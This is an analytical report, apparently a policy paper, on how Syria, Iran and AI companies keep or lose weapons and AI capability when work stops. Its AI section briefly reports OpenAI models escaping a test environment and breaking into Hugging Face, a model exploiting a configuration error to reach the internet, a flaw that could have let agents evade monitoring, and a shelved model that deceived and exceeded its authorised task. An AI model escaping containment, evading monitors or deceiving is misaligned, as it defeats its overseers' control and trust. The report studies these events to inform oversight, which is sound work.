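Most of the evidence from Syria concerns objects and documents. It shows that the government kept munitions, chemicals and at least one production facility out of its declaration. There is much less evidence about whether Syria's chemists and engineers could run a programme today.

| Evidence | Stocks and equipment | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin attack in April 2017 | Consistent with a hidden stock | Also consistent with new production after 2014 |
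| Bombs and rockets found in May 2026 | Syria kept undeclared munitions | Almost no information |
| Production facility declared in June 2026 | Syria had left out a facility | Staff presumably worked there once |
| More than 100,000 pages of documents | May lead inspectors to more sites | Some explicit knowledge survived |
| Interviews with former experts | May lead inspectors to more sites | Some staff can still describe the work |

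A former expert who can explain what happened at a site ten years ago may not be able to repeat the work, particularly without his old colleagues. The interviews were meant to complete the declaration, so they covered what people remembered rather than what they could still do. The OPCW's assessment of Syria's needs includes expertise and trained staff to handle and destroy the remnants safely. This suggests that the new authorities cannot count on enough experienced people even for disposal, though former staff may be abroad, in custody or unwilling to help.

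Until 2024, skill mattered less in Syria than it did in South Africa or Iraq. A government with hidden weapons can use them without rebuilding a programme, so its reconstitution time may be close to zero however many of its specialists have left. Once inspectors have found and destroyed what remains, any restart would depend much more on specialists, and inspectors have hardly begun to assess what those specialists can still do.

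## Iran, 2003 to 2026: a halted programme, its staff and the killing of scientists

Iran halted an organised nuclear weapons effort in 2003 but kept many of the people who had worked on it in state jobs and universities. It denies that the effort ever existed. Israel treated Iran's nuclear specialists as part of the capability it wanted to destroy, whereas inspectors in Syria concentrated on weapons and documents. Israel is widely believed to have killed several of these specialists between 2010 and 2020, and it killed many more in 2025 and 2026, in two wars it fought alongside the United States.

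### The Amad Plan and the bodies that followed it

The work began in the late 1980s in the Physics Research Centre, a body linked to the defence ministry in Tehran. By the early 2000s it had become the Amad Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. IAEA (2011) gives the fullest official history. It draws on information from more than ten governments, including over a thousand pages of documents from one of them, and on the agency's own inquiries. Most of the Amad work seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003. It covered the design of a nuclear explosive, a secret source of uranium and the modification of a missile to carry a new warhead.

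In late 2003 senior officials issued a "halt order", apparently because they were worried about the security situation in Iraq, which the United States had just invaded. Staff stayed on to write down what each project had achieved before Iran cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Iran seems to have made sure its records were complete, whereas South Africa shredded its papers when it ended its programme.

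Fakhrizadeh remained in charge of a series of successor bodies. The first had at least seven research centres. Their work had conventional military uses and drew on university laboratories and students. In 2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology and merged the centres into it. By February 2011 he was running the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials, SPND.

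The universities gave former Amad staff careers and supplied SPND with recruits. In 2016 an Islamic Azad University branch in Tehran agreed to work with a body called the Institute of Applied Physics to equip radiation laboratories, and to help it recruit postgraduates. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies this body as a front for SPND, partly because the two shared a telephone number and street address.

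### Three accounts of what stopped

In an assessment published in December 2007, the American intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*, they had only moderate confidence that the programme had not restarted by mid-2007, and moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option open.

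Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, explains that a footnote in the estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert work on uranium. This definition excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which was the main target of American policy because it could bring Iran close to a bomb. Many readers missed the exclusion and thought the estimate meant that the danger had passed. Iran could have stopped all its design work and still shortened a later restart, because enrichment would supply the material that usually takes longest to get.

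The agencies had tightened their checks on sources after their failure over Iraq. In June 2007 their draft still repeated an earlier judgement that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, but they revised the draft after receiving new intelligence. Until at least early 2012, American officials repeated the finding that Iran had halted its programme, although the head of military intelligence added in 2010 that "we don't know what we don't know".

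The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reached a similar conclusion. The agency found that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards without coordination, including computer modelling of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009. The agency called this modelling incomplete and fragmented. It found that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. It had no credible indications of relevant work after 2009, but it knew less about the years after 2003 than about those before. It also said that Iran's extensive activities at one military site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

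In 2018 Israel took an archive of Amad papers from Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security describes memoranda of meetings that Amad's technical committee held over eight days in August and September 2003, after orders to shrink the programme. The participants divided future work into a secret part and an open part that they could explain as something else. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist, told colleagues that staff numbers would not fall. Masoud Alimohammadi wanted to document all the scientific work and keep the "quality staff".

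The Institute reads the memoranda as a plan to continue the weapons programme in a redesigned form. If genuine, they are strong evidence of the managers' intentions but weaker evidence of what happened next, because the meetings took place before or around the time of the halt order. Israel also had an interest in showing that Iran had never given up the programme. The IAEA repeated its 2015 assessment in a May 2018 statement (IAEA (2018)).

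| Account | What stopped | What continued | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate, 2007 | Weapon design and covert uranium work | Declared enrichment; the option of a weapon | High confidence in the halt, moderate confidence that it had lasted to mid-2007 |
| IAEA assessment, 2015 | The coordinated effort | Some separate activities, including modelling to 2009 | No credible indications after 2009, with limited access |
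| Archive memoranda, 2003 | Amad in its existing form | Staff, records, and open and secret work, if Iran followed the plan | Direct evidence of a plan, little about its results |

All three accounts are consistent with Iran keeping a substantial capability. They differ on whether the people at SPND were preserving old knowledge or adding to it, which affects how much Iran lost when they died.

Iran's denial contradicts all of these accounts. In 2008 it said the allegations were based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. In 2015 it told the IAEA that there had been no coordinated weapons programme and no Amad Plan as part of one. Yet it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved, and it let inspectors visit two workshops that matched those in the disputed documents. The match makes it less likely that the documents were entirely forged, though it does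 not prove what Iran used the workshops for.

### Killings one at a time, 2010 to 2020

The Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025, most of them in 2010–2012 and 2020. Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, who both spoke at the 2003 meetings, were killed in 2010. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, another participant, narrowly survived an assassination attempt and became head of Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation in 2011. Israel is widely believed to have killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020.

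The Institute thinks Iran could manage these losses in the long run. That is plausible because the attacks were years apart and most of each victim's colleagues survived. A replacement could still ask someone who knew the work, which the laser builders in Collins's study also needed to do. SPND also continued after its founder's death and had a new head by the next large attack.

### The scientists who died in June 2025

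Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an Israeli ambassador's claim that the strikes killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, nine of them in the first attacks on 13 June. The Israeli military published 11 names, and the Institute for Science and International Security added eight from Iranian media, for a total of 19.

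The higher total is a poor measure of lost weapons expertise, because the Institute found no evidence connecting any of the eight to Amad or SPND. One was an AI researcher who died after an explosion in a building across from his home. Another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Sources disagree on whether a third was a nuclear scientist, a scholar of international relations or a young engineer.

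The eleven people on the Israeli list were senior. According to the Institute, their average age was 60, nine had worked on Amad, and all had links to SPND, where six had been senior managers. Ten held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. Six had expertise in explosives, four in the instruments used to study component tests, and at least three in computer simulation. Some had more than one speciality, and two also had links to foreign purchasing.

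Sources hostile to each other agree on much of this. The United States had already sanctioned several of the men for work at SPND. Iranian media called one of them, Mansour Asgari, a founder of the country's nuclear industry and a close colleague of Fakhrizadeh. Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* also links Tehranchi and two others to weapons work. Much less public evidence exists about what the men were doing in 2025, and some claims about their recent work come from unnamed Western officials.

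The Institute says that Israel also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in a basement in Tehran, apparently at SPND's headquarters. Nobody outside Iran can be sure that this was the last copy in the country.

### The strikes of 2026

Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first wave of strikes killed SPND's head, Jabal Amelian. On 28 March a strike in the western city of Borujerd killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). He had survived an attack in June 2025 in which his wife died.

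The targets now included people far below that rank. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist whose public record consisted of a few papers and a doctoral place at a Tehran university. His mother said he had died in an attack. An Israeli security source told the reporters that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "also the ranks that could replace them".

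If Israel had killed only the experienced scientists, their former students could eventually have taken over. It also attacked younger staff and university departments to try to prevent the training of successors. Preventing that training is one of the conditions for MacKenzie and Spinardi's "uninvention".

A few weeks of bombing probably could not achieve this across a whole university system. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV claims in *'Stronger than before'* (2026) that a laser and plasma institute at Shahid Beheshti University resumed work within days of a damaging attack on 3 April. Press TV had reason to exaggerate the recovery, and researchers can resume some work without replacing the people or equipment they have lost. In June the two governments announced a deal to halt the war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

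### Legal and moral objections

The laws of war allow attacks on enemy soldiers but protect civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It is disputed whether a professor who advises a weapons organisation is taking a direct part. Some of the dead may have had military status. One of the eleven on the Israeli list was reportedly a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards. The killings between 2010 and 2020 are harder to justify legally because they took place outside open war. The deaths of relatives and neighbours also raise the question of whether the attackers took enough care and whether the harm to bystanders was excessive.

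The main argument for the killings is that a nuclear weapon could kill far more people. The strength of that argument depends partly on how close Iran was to building one. American intelligence assessments had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon, according to Salem and Shalev, although many experts thought it was collecting the knowledge it would need. If those assessments were right, Israel killed people for what they might be asked to do later. That objection is even stronger for junior researchers, whom Israel may have attacked because they could one day replace someone else.

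Iran asked the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include China and Russia, to condemn the attacks on its institutions and help protect scientific facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran seeks SCO action to safeguard scientific infrastructure after US-Israeli strikes* (2026).

### Whether the deaths cost Iran years

The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran will find it much harder to recover this time. Because leaks were such a concern in the programme, probably only a few people knew how all the parts of the latest work fitted together. The dead also included people who had managed a weapons project and seen components tested, while their students had presumably read about such work at most. CSIS similarly warns that the loss of tacit knowledge could lengthen Iran's timetable. Neither estimates the delay in years.

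CSIS illustrates its point with centrifuges and uranium processing, where operators need long practice. But only two of the eleven people on the published list of the dead had worked on centrifuges, and both had done theoretical work. Most of the people who knew how to run Iran's enrichment plants may have survived, so the deaths probably did more damage to weapon design and testing than to enrichment.

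Iranian officials played down the loss, with one saying that "hundreds of nuclear scientists can replace those who were martyred". But the president of Shahid Beheshti University said that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted by Fox News, expects Iran to find new managers and scientists but thinks that their predecessors' experience will be hard to replace. Some of the dead had supervised many graduate students, and the 2003 documentation may survive. Those students and documents would help a new team, although a student trained in unclassified physics would not have learned how to run a weapons project.

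How much capability Iran lost when Israel killed its scientists depends on what they had been doing since 2003. Most of the Amad work lasted about two years and never got beyond feasibility studies, according to the IAEA. If the scientists did little weapons work after 2009, Israel killed people whose weapons experience was brief and at least 15 years old, and much of their skill had probably faded. If they were still refining designs at SPND, as some Western officials claim, the loss was greater and the killings should cause a longer delay.

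The men's average age was 60, so many would have retired within ten years or so. Their deaths meant that Iran lost their expertise sooner, along with the time they would have had to train successors. American designers thought it took five years to train a useful newcomer, but a new Iranian team might need less training to make a simple first bomb, particularly if some former Amad staff were still alive to help.

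### People, plants and uranium on the critical path

The killings delay a restart only if rebuilding the team takes longer than everything else a restart requires. Iran would also need usable uranium and working plants to process it, and outsiders do not know how long it would take to secure either.

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. CSIS calculates that about that much uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for nine or ten weapons. Satellite images from July showed extensive damage at the three main sites and work to stabilise them, but no rush to resume enrichment. Construction continued at an underground site near Natanz that the strikes had not hit. CSIS thinks the strikes probably destroyed Iran's ability to turn its enriched uranium into metal, a necessary step in making a weapon.

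American officials have given different accounts of the damage. A preliminary military intelligence assessment suggested that Iran had moved some of the uranium before the strikes and that its centrifuges were largely intact, though the agency that wrote it had low confidence in it (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. She also said that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were now closed with cement (Hall and Schneid, 2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said at the same hearing that Iran was continuing its nuclear development (Jewish Insider, 2026).

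The table uses invented numbers, not estimates for Iran, to show why these differences matter. Its assumptions are that the team and the material can be prepared in parallel, that an intact team needs one year and that a depleted team needs three.

| Situation | Years until the material is ready | Restart with team intact | Restart with team depleted | Delay from the killings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
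| Iran can reach its uranium and has a hidden plant | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Iran can reach its uranium but must rebuild its plants | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iran must produce new uranium | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In this example, the killings set Iran back most when it has kept both its uranium and a plant, and not at all when it has to produce the material again. They would therefore be most useful to Israel as a precaution in case it could not find or destroy Iran's stock of uranium.

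The delays also overlap. Compared with the best case for Iran, losing only the plants would add one year and losing only the people would add two. Losing both would add two years rather than three, because Iran could rebuild the plants while it trained a new team.

Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris gave one of the few public estimates of how long Iran would need to rebuild its weapons programme. In April 2026 she told Salem and Shalev that, if the war stopped, Iran could in theory carry out a rapid effort to build a simple bomb within one to two years, using its existing uranium and knowledge. By then Israel had killed most of the senior people whose deaths are public, so if she is right, their loss cannot have added more than two years to the time Iran needs.

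Her estimate depends on Iran being able to reach the uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said at about the same time that it was probably in Isfahan and that Iran might be able to move it. CSIS thinks Iran is unlikely to build a bomb without enriching the uranium further, because such a weapon would be too large for a missile and would be a poor deterrent. If Iran wanted a small arsenal of missile warheads, it would need more time and more of the skills it has lost.

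### Effects on motive

The killings may make scientists less willing to work on weapons. During the 2025 war Israel used social media to warn a much larger group than those it killed that it would kill them too if they worked on weapons, and it offered rewards and safety to informants. Lamson thinks fear could reduce the motivation of the dead scientists' successors. Fear could also make a secret programme less efficient, because managers who suspect that a colleague is an informant will tell each other less. Ouagrham-Gormley found that this kind of secrecy worsened the Soviet biological programme's problems.

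The attacks did not deter everyone. Abbasi-Davani survived an attempt on his life and later said on Iranian television that he would work on a nuclear weapon if asked. Fouladvand was still SPND's head of research nine months after the attack that killed his wife. But scientists who quietly turned down such work would not appear in the news, so these two cases are weak evidence of how many refused.

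After the 2025 strikes, some experts feared that Iran would be pushed towards building a weapon, because it had lost much of its protection but kept part of its capability. Gabbard told the Senate that Iran still intended to rebuild enrichment, according to Al-Monitor (2026). That doesn't show a decision to build a bomb, since Iran also claims a right to enrich uranium for civilian use. The 2026 war also killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. If Mojtaba wants a bomb more than his father did, the attacks may have made a restart more likely, even though it would take longer.

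### The risk that expertise is sold

Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that Iranian nuclear scientists might sell their expertise to other states or armed groups. She thought the immediate risk of nuclear material reaching the black market was low but would rise if the government collapsed or lost control of parts of the country.

Many people predicted a mass exodus of Soviet scientists, but it did not happen in the nuclear field, which suggests some caution about predicting one from Iran. But Russian scientists had grants from abroad and did not have to fear that a foreign air force would bomb their homes. An Iranian specialist whose laboratory is gone may have more reason to leave. Israel's offer to informants gave some scientists another way out, although it paid for secrets, not civilian work. As in South Africa, the programme's suppliers may also have skills to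 sell.

### Inspectors' access in November 2026

Iran had still not let the IAEA into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling". The agency had not visited them since June 2025, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four governments said the only inspections in Iran since February 2026 had been at the Bushehr power station (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). In September the agency's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its obligations.

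The IAEA is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or condition. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium, but they cannot show whether any of it has been moved.

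The agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. The distinction matters because in Iraq, four years without inspectors made it easier to believe in a programme that did not exist.

Iran blames the attacks for the inspectors' loss of access. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador in Vienna as saying that holding Iran responsible would be blaming the victim. Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end and Iran has credible guarantees against further strikes. The Western governments reply that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement on its own. Grossi has proposed "incremental steps" to bring the inspectors back,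 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Monitoring the people will be harder still. In 2011 Iran told the IAEA that Asghar Hashemitabar worked in its nuclear programme, but refused to let inspectors question him. Israel killed him in June 2025. There is no evidence that the agency's information led to his death, but Iran now has a stronger reason to withhold its scientists' names and workplaces, and the scientists have a strong reason to avoid interviews. In Iraq, the disappearance of a whole group of specialists from its usual work would have been a warning sign, but an Iranian team hiding from air strikes would look much the same as one that has restarted a weapons programme.

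## AI companies: what stays and what leaves when work stops

No state or company has dismantled a frontier AI programme under verification, so the evidence comes from companies that paused training, cancelled a release or lost a team to a rival. In most of these cases someone intended to continue the work, so they are better evidence of how quickly AI work can restart than of how much capability a real closure would remove.

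### What an AI effort leaves behind

To make a frontier model, a company first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text and other data. The base model can continue a piece of text but does not reliably follow instructions. The company then trains it further, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour the behaviour that scored well. Developers use the term "training environments" for the tasks and the software that sets and scores them.

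When work stops, the company still has the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company also has algorithmic knowledge, or knowledge of what methods, settings and data make training work better for the same computing power.

| What remains | How someone could take it elsewhere | What removing it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy a file | Deleting every copy, including backups and partners' copies |
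| Code and logs | Copy files, or rewrite the main parts from memory | Deleting them from servers, laptops and archives |
| Data and training environments | Copy files, or collect the public data again | Deleting the company's copies; public sources remain |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Read it in papers and code, or hire someone who remembers it | Impossible for published methods or people's memories |
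| Chips | Sell, rent out or move them | Destroying them or putting them to other work |
| Staff | Hire them | Dispersing them, though they keep what they know |

A model's weights have no close equivalent in a weapons programme. Like fissile material, they are slow and expensive to produce, but anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inspector could watch a company wipe its servers and still not know whether a copy existed elsewhere. Accounting for material, as the IAEA did for South Africa's uranium, would not reveal a copy, because copying a file uses up no material.

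Chips are much easier to count because nobody can copy them and they fill large buildings. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But companies also use these chips to run finished models for customers, so a company that stopped training would still have a good commercial reason to keep them.

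How long a company would take to rebuild depends on what survives. A company that still has its weights, chips and staff can resume as soon as it decides to. If it has deleted only the weights, it has to repeat the training, which would probably take months, but it can skip many of the earlier failed experiments. Former staff who have only their memories would also need money, chips, data and new code.

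### The pauses at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned RL run for longer.

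While OpenAI's large training run was paused, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but at the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October without internet access. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments.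 The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which engineers fixed.

OpenAI kept its staff, weights, code and chips throughout, so these pauses resemble the strikes at the aircraft factories, after which costs soon returned to normal. The pauses were also too short for anyone to measure forgetting. Even at the fastest rate of forgetting economists estimated for the wartime shipyards, a team would lose about an eighth of its experience in a two-week stop, and OpenAI's researchers had not stopped working.

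New security rules required engineers to move each kind of work into a more isolated environment before restarting it, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. The company therefore restarted with slightly higher running costs, but its staff knew more about containing their models.

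Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from OpenAI. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed its internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Confirming a halt would be harder for an outsider, because the company would have to show that no training was happening anywhere.

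### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did better on complex tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. According to the same summary, OpenAI planned to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, and the September pause had not affected GPT-6.1.

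OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. The company called it its most capable model for complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 uses the base model from GPT-6.1. If it does, OpenAI needed at most seven weeks to retrain the shelved model into one it was willing to sell; if not, it already had another model well advanced. The second possibility is realistic because a spokesperson said on the day of the cancellation that more models were in development, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

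Either way, the cancellation took a product off the market, but OpenAI kept the capability. South Africa similarly dismantled its bombs and kept the uranium. A government that judged AI progress by public releases would have seen a setback in September, even though OpenAI had a model that was better at some tasks than anything it was selling.

### Three teams that moved or nearly moved

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to join them unless the board resigned. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so the move never happened.

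Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had extensive rights to its technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that his company could continue the work itself because it had the people, chips and data. He wanted to reassure customers, but his prediction was believable because staff who moved to Microsoft would have had suitable chips and a licence to use much of what they had built. A rival without those rights would have had to train a new model from scratch. OpenAI would have kept its model weights but had few people left to improve them.

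In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. In August 2025, 17 months later, Microsoft previewed what it called its first foundation model trained entirely in-house. The team may have needed much less time, since Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted the models Microsoft could train on its own, and Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime.

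Inflection kept its weights when its staff left. Earlier that month, it had announced a model that it described as close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. By November 2024, its new chief executive was saying it no longer competed to build the most advanced models. This is some of the best evidence that a company can keep its weights but lose the ability to build better models. It is not conclusive, because Inflection had also struggled to make money and might have stopped competing even if its staff had stayed.

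Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, a company that made AI coding tools. It hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the researchers. Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion, and the deal included a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Four months later Google released Antigravity, a coding tool that Mohan's team had worked on. Google already had models, chips and customers, so the new staff did not have to supply them. Windsurf kept its product and most of its roughly 250 employees, and within days another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy it. Google and Cognition then each had part of the original team and the right to use its technology.

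Both buyers paid for a licence as well as for staff. They may have wanted the licence for the code and weights, or only for protection from a lawsuit, so the prices do not show what the staff alone were worth.

### xAI's trade-secret suits

Staff may also take files that their new employer has no licence to use. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking its secrets. The court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

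Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. On 15 June she dismissed the amended version, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI also had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. xAI cannot file the case again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

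The ruling concerned whether xAI had alleged enough against OpenAI. It did not establish that the former employees had taken nothing. A company can search its own logs for suspicious downloads, but it can't see what happens to the files at a competitor, and it needs that evidence to make its case. Inspectors would have the same difficulty if former staff took files from a closed programme.

Nothing in the rulings indicates that OpenAI gained a new capability by hiring these people. It already had frontier models, so it had less to gain from xAI's code than a newcomer would. The law protects only secrets. California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, and engineers bring their experience with them even if they take no files.

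### What retained methods are worth in computing power

AI developers can express the value of better methods as the computing power those methods save. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of r each year. Someone who has t more years of methods than a competitor then needs:

compute with newer methods = compute with older methods ÷ r^t

If methods improve threefold a year, two years of improvement cut the requirement ninefold. At sixfold a year, they cut it 36-fold.

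In an invented example, a result might need 90,000 chips for three months using the older methods. A group that had also kept the methods from the next two years could match it in the same time with 10,000 chips at the threefold rate, or 2,500 at the sixfold rate. Needing fewer chips would make the group easier to finance and harder to find.

Published estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The study's central estimate was 2.83-fold a year, at which the computing power needed halves every eight months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can still restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

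| Improvement each year | Saving after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.83-fold | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 60-fold | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 |

At the highest rate, the group in the example would need only 25 chips. Because the rate compounds, different estimates of it can lead, after a few years, to different conclusions about whether a restart would need a data centre or a single rack of computers.

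The estimates differ partly because researchers have to compare models that vary in many ways at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much less computing power newer models need for a fixed level of capability and how much more capability they get from a fixed amount of computing power. Its estimates of the second range from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year, with a median of about 0.4. According to the paper, comparing models released close together can be misleading. If one model needs a fifth of the computing power of another released a month earlier, treating that month as typical implies an improvement of about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year.

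A more basic objection is that better methods may not save the same share of computing power in training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains came from building larger models, because some methods save a much greater share in large runs than in small ones. It finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

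After a halt, a small group working in secret might save much less than ninefold from two years of methods, because it could not train at the scale where they help most. Researchers published both of those changes, so closing a company could not remove them. A closed company would keep to itself only its more recent, unpublished methods, and nobody outside can measure their value.

Methods could also keep improving after large training runs stop, since researchers can test many ideas on small models. *The Closing Window* points out that limits on computing power would have to tighten as methods improved. If staff can still get the chips, the methods they remember are therefore at least as useful when they restart as when they stopped.

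### How long a lead stays exclusive

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of capability. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

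The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. It also notes that the outside services researchers use to run open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge models by commercial use and consider two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue.

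If every AI company with closed models deleted their weights, anyone could still download open models about as good as the best closed ones from four to eight months earlier, and nobody could recall those files. If only one company shut down, even less capability would be lost, because its competitors would continue and its unpublished methods would soon lose most of their value.

If the lag of four to eight months came entirely from better methods, it would be equivalent to having 1.4 to 3.3 times the computing power, at improvement rates of threefold to sixfold a year. That is well below the ninefold figure. The estimate is only a rough guide, because open-weight developers may also lag for lack of chips. They can also catch up by training on the answers of closed models, which they could no longer do if those models disappeared. The lag therefore shows how quickly others reach the same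 results, but not whether they have learned the same methods.

### Tacit skill in AI

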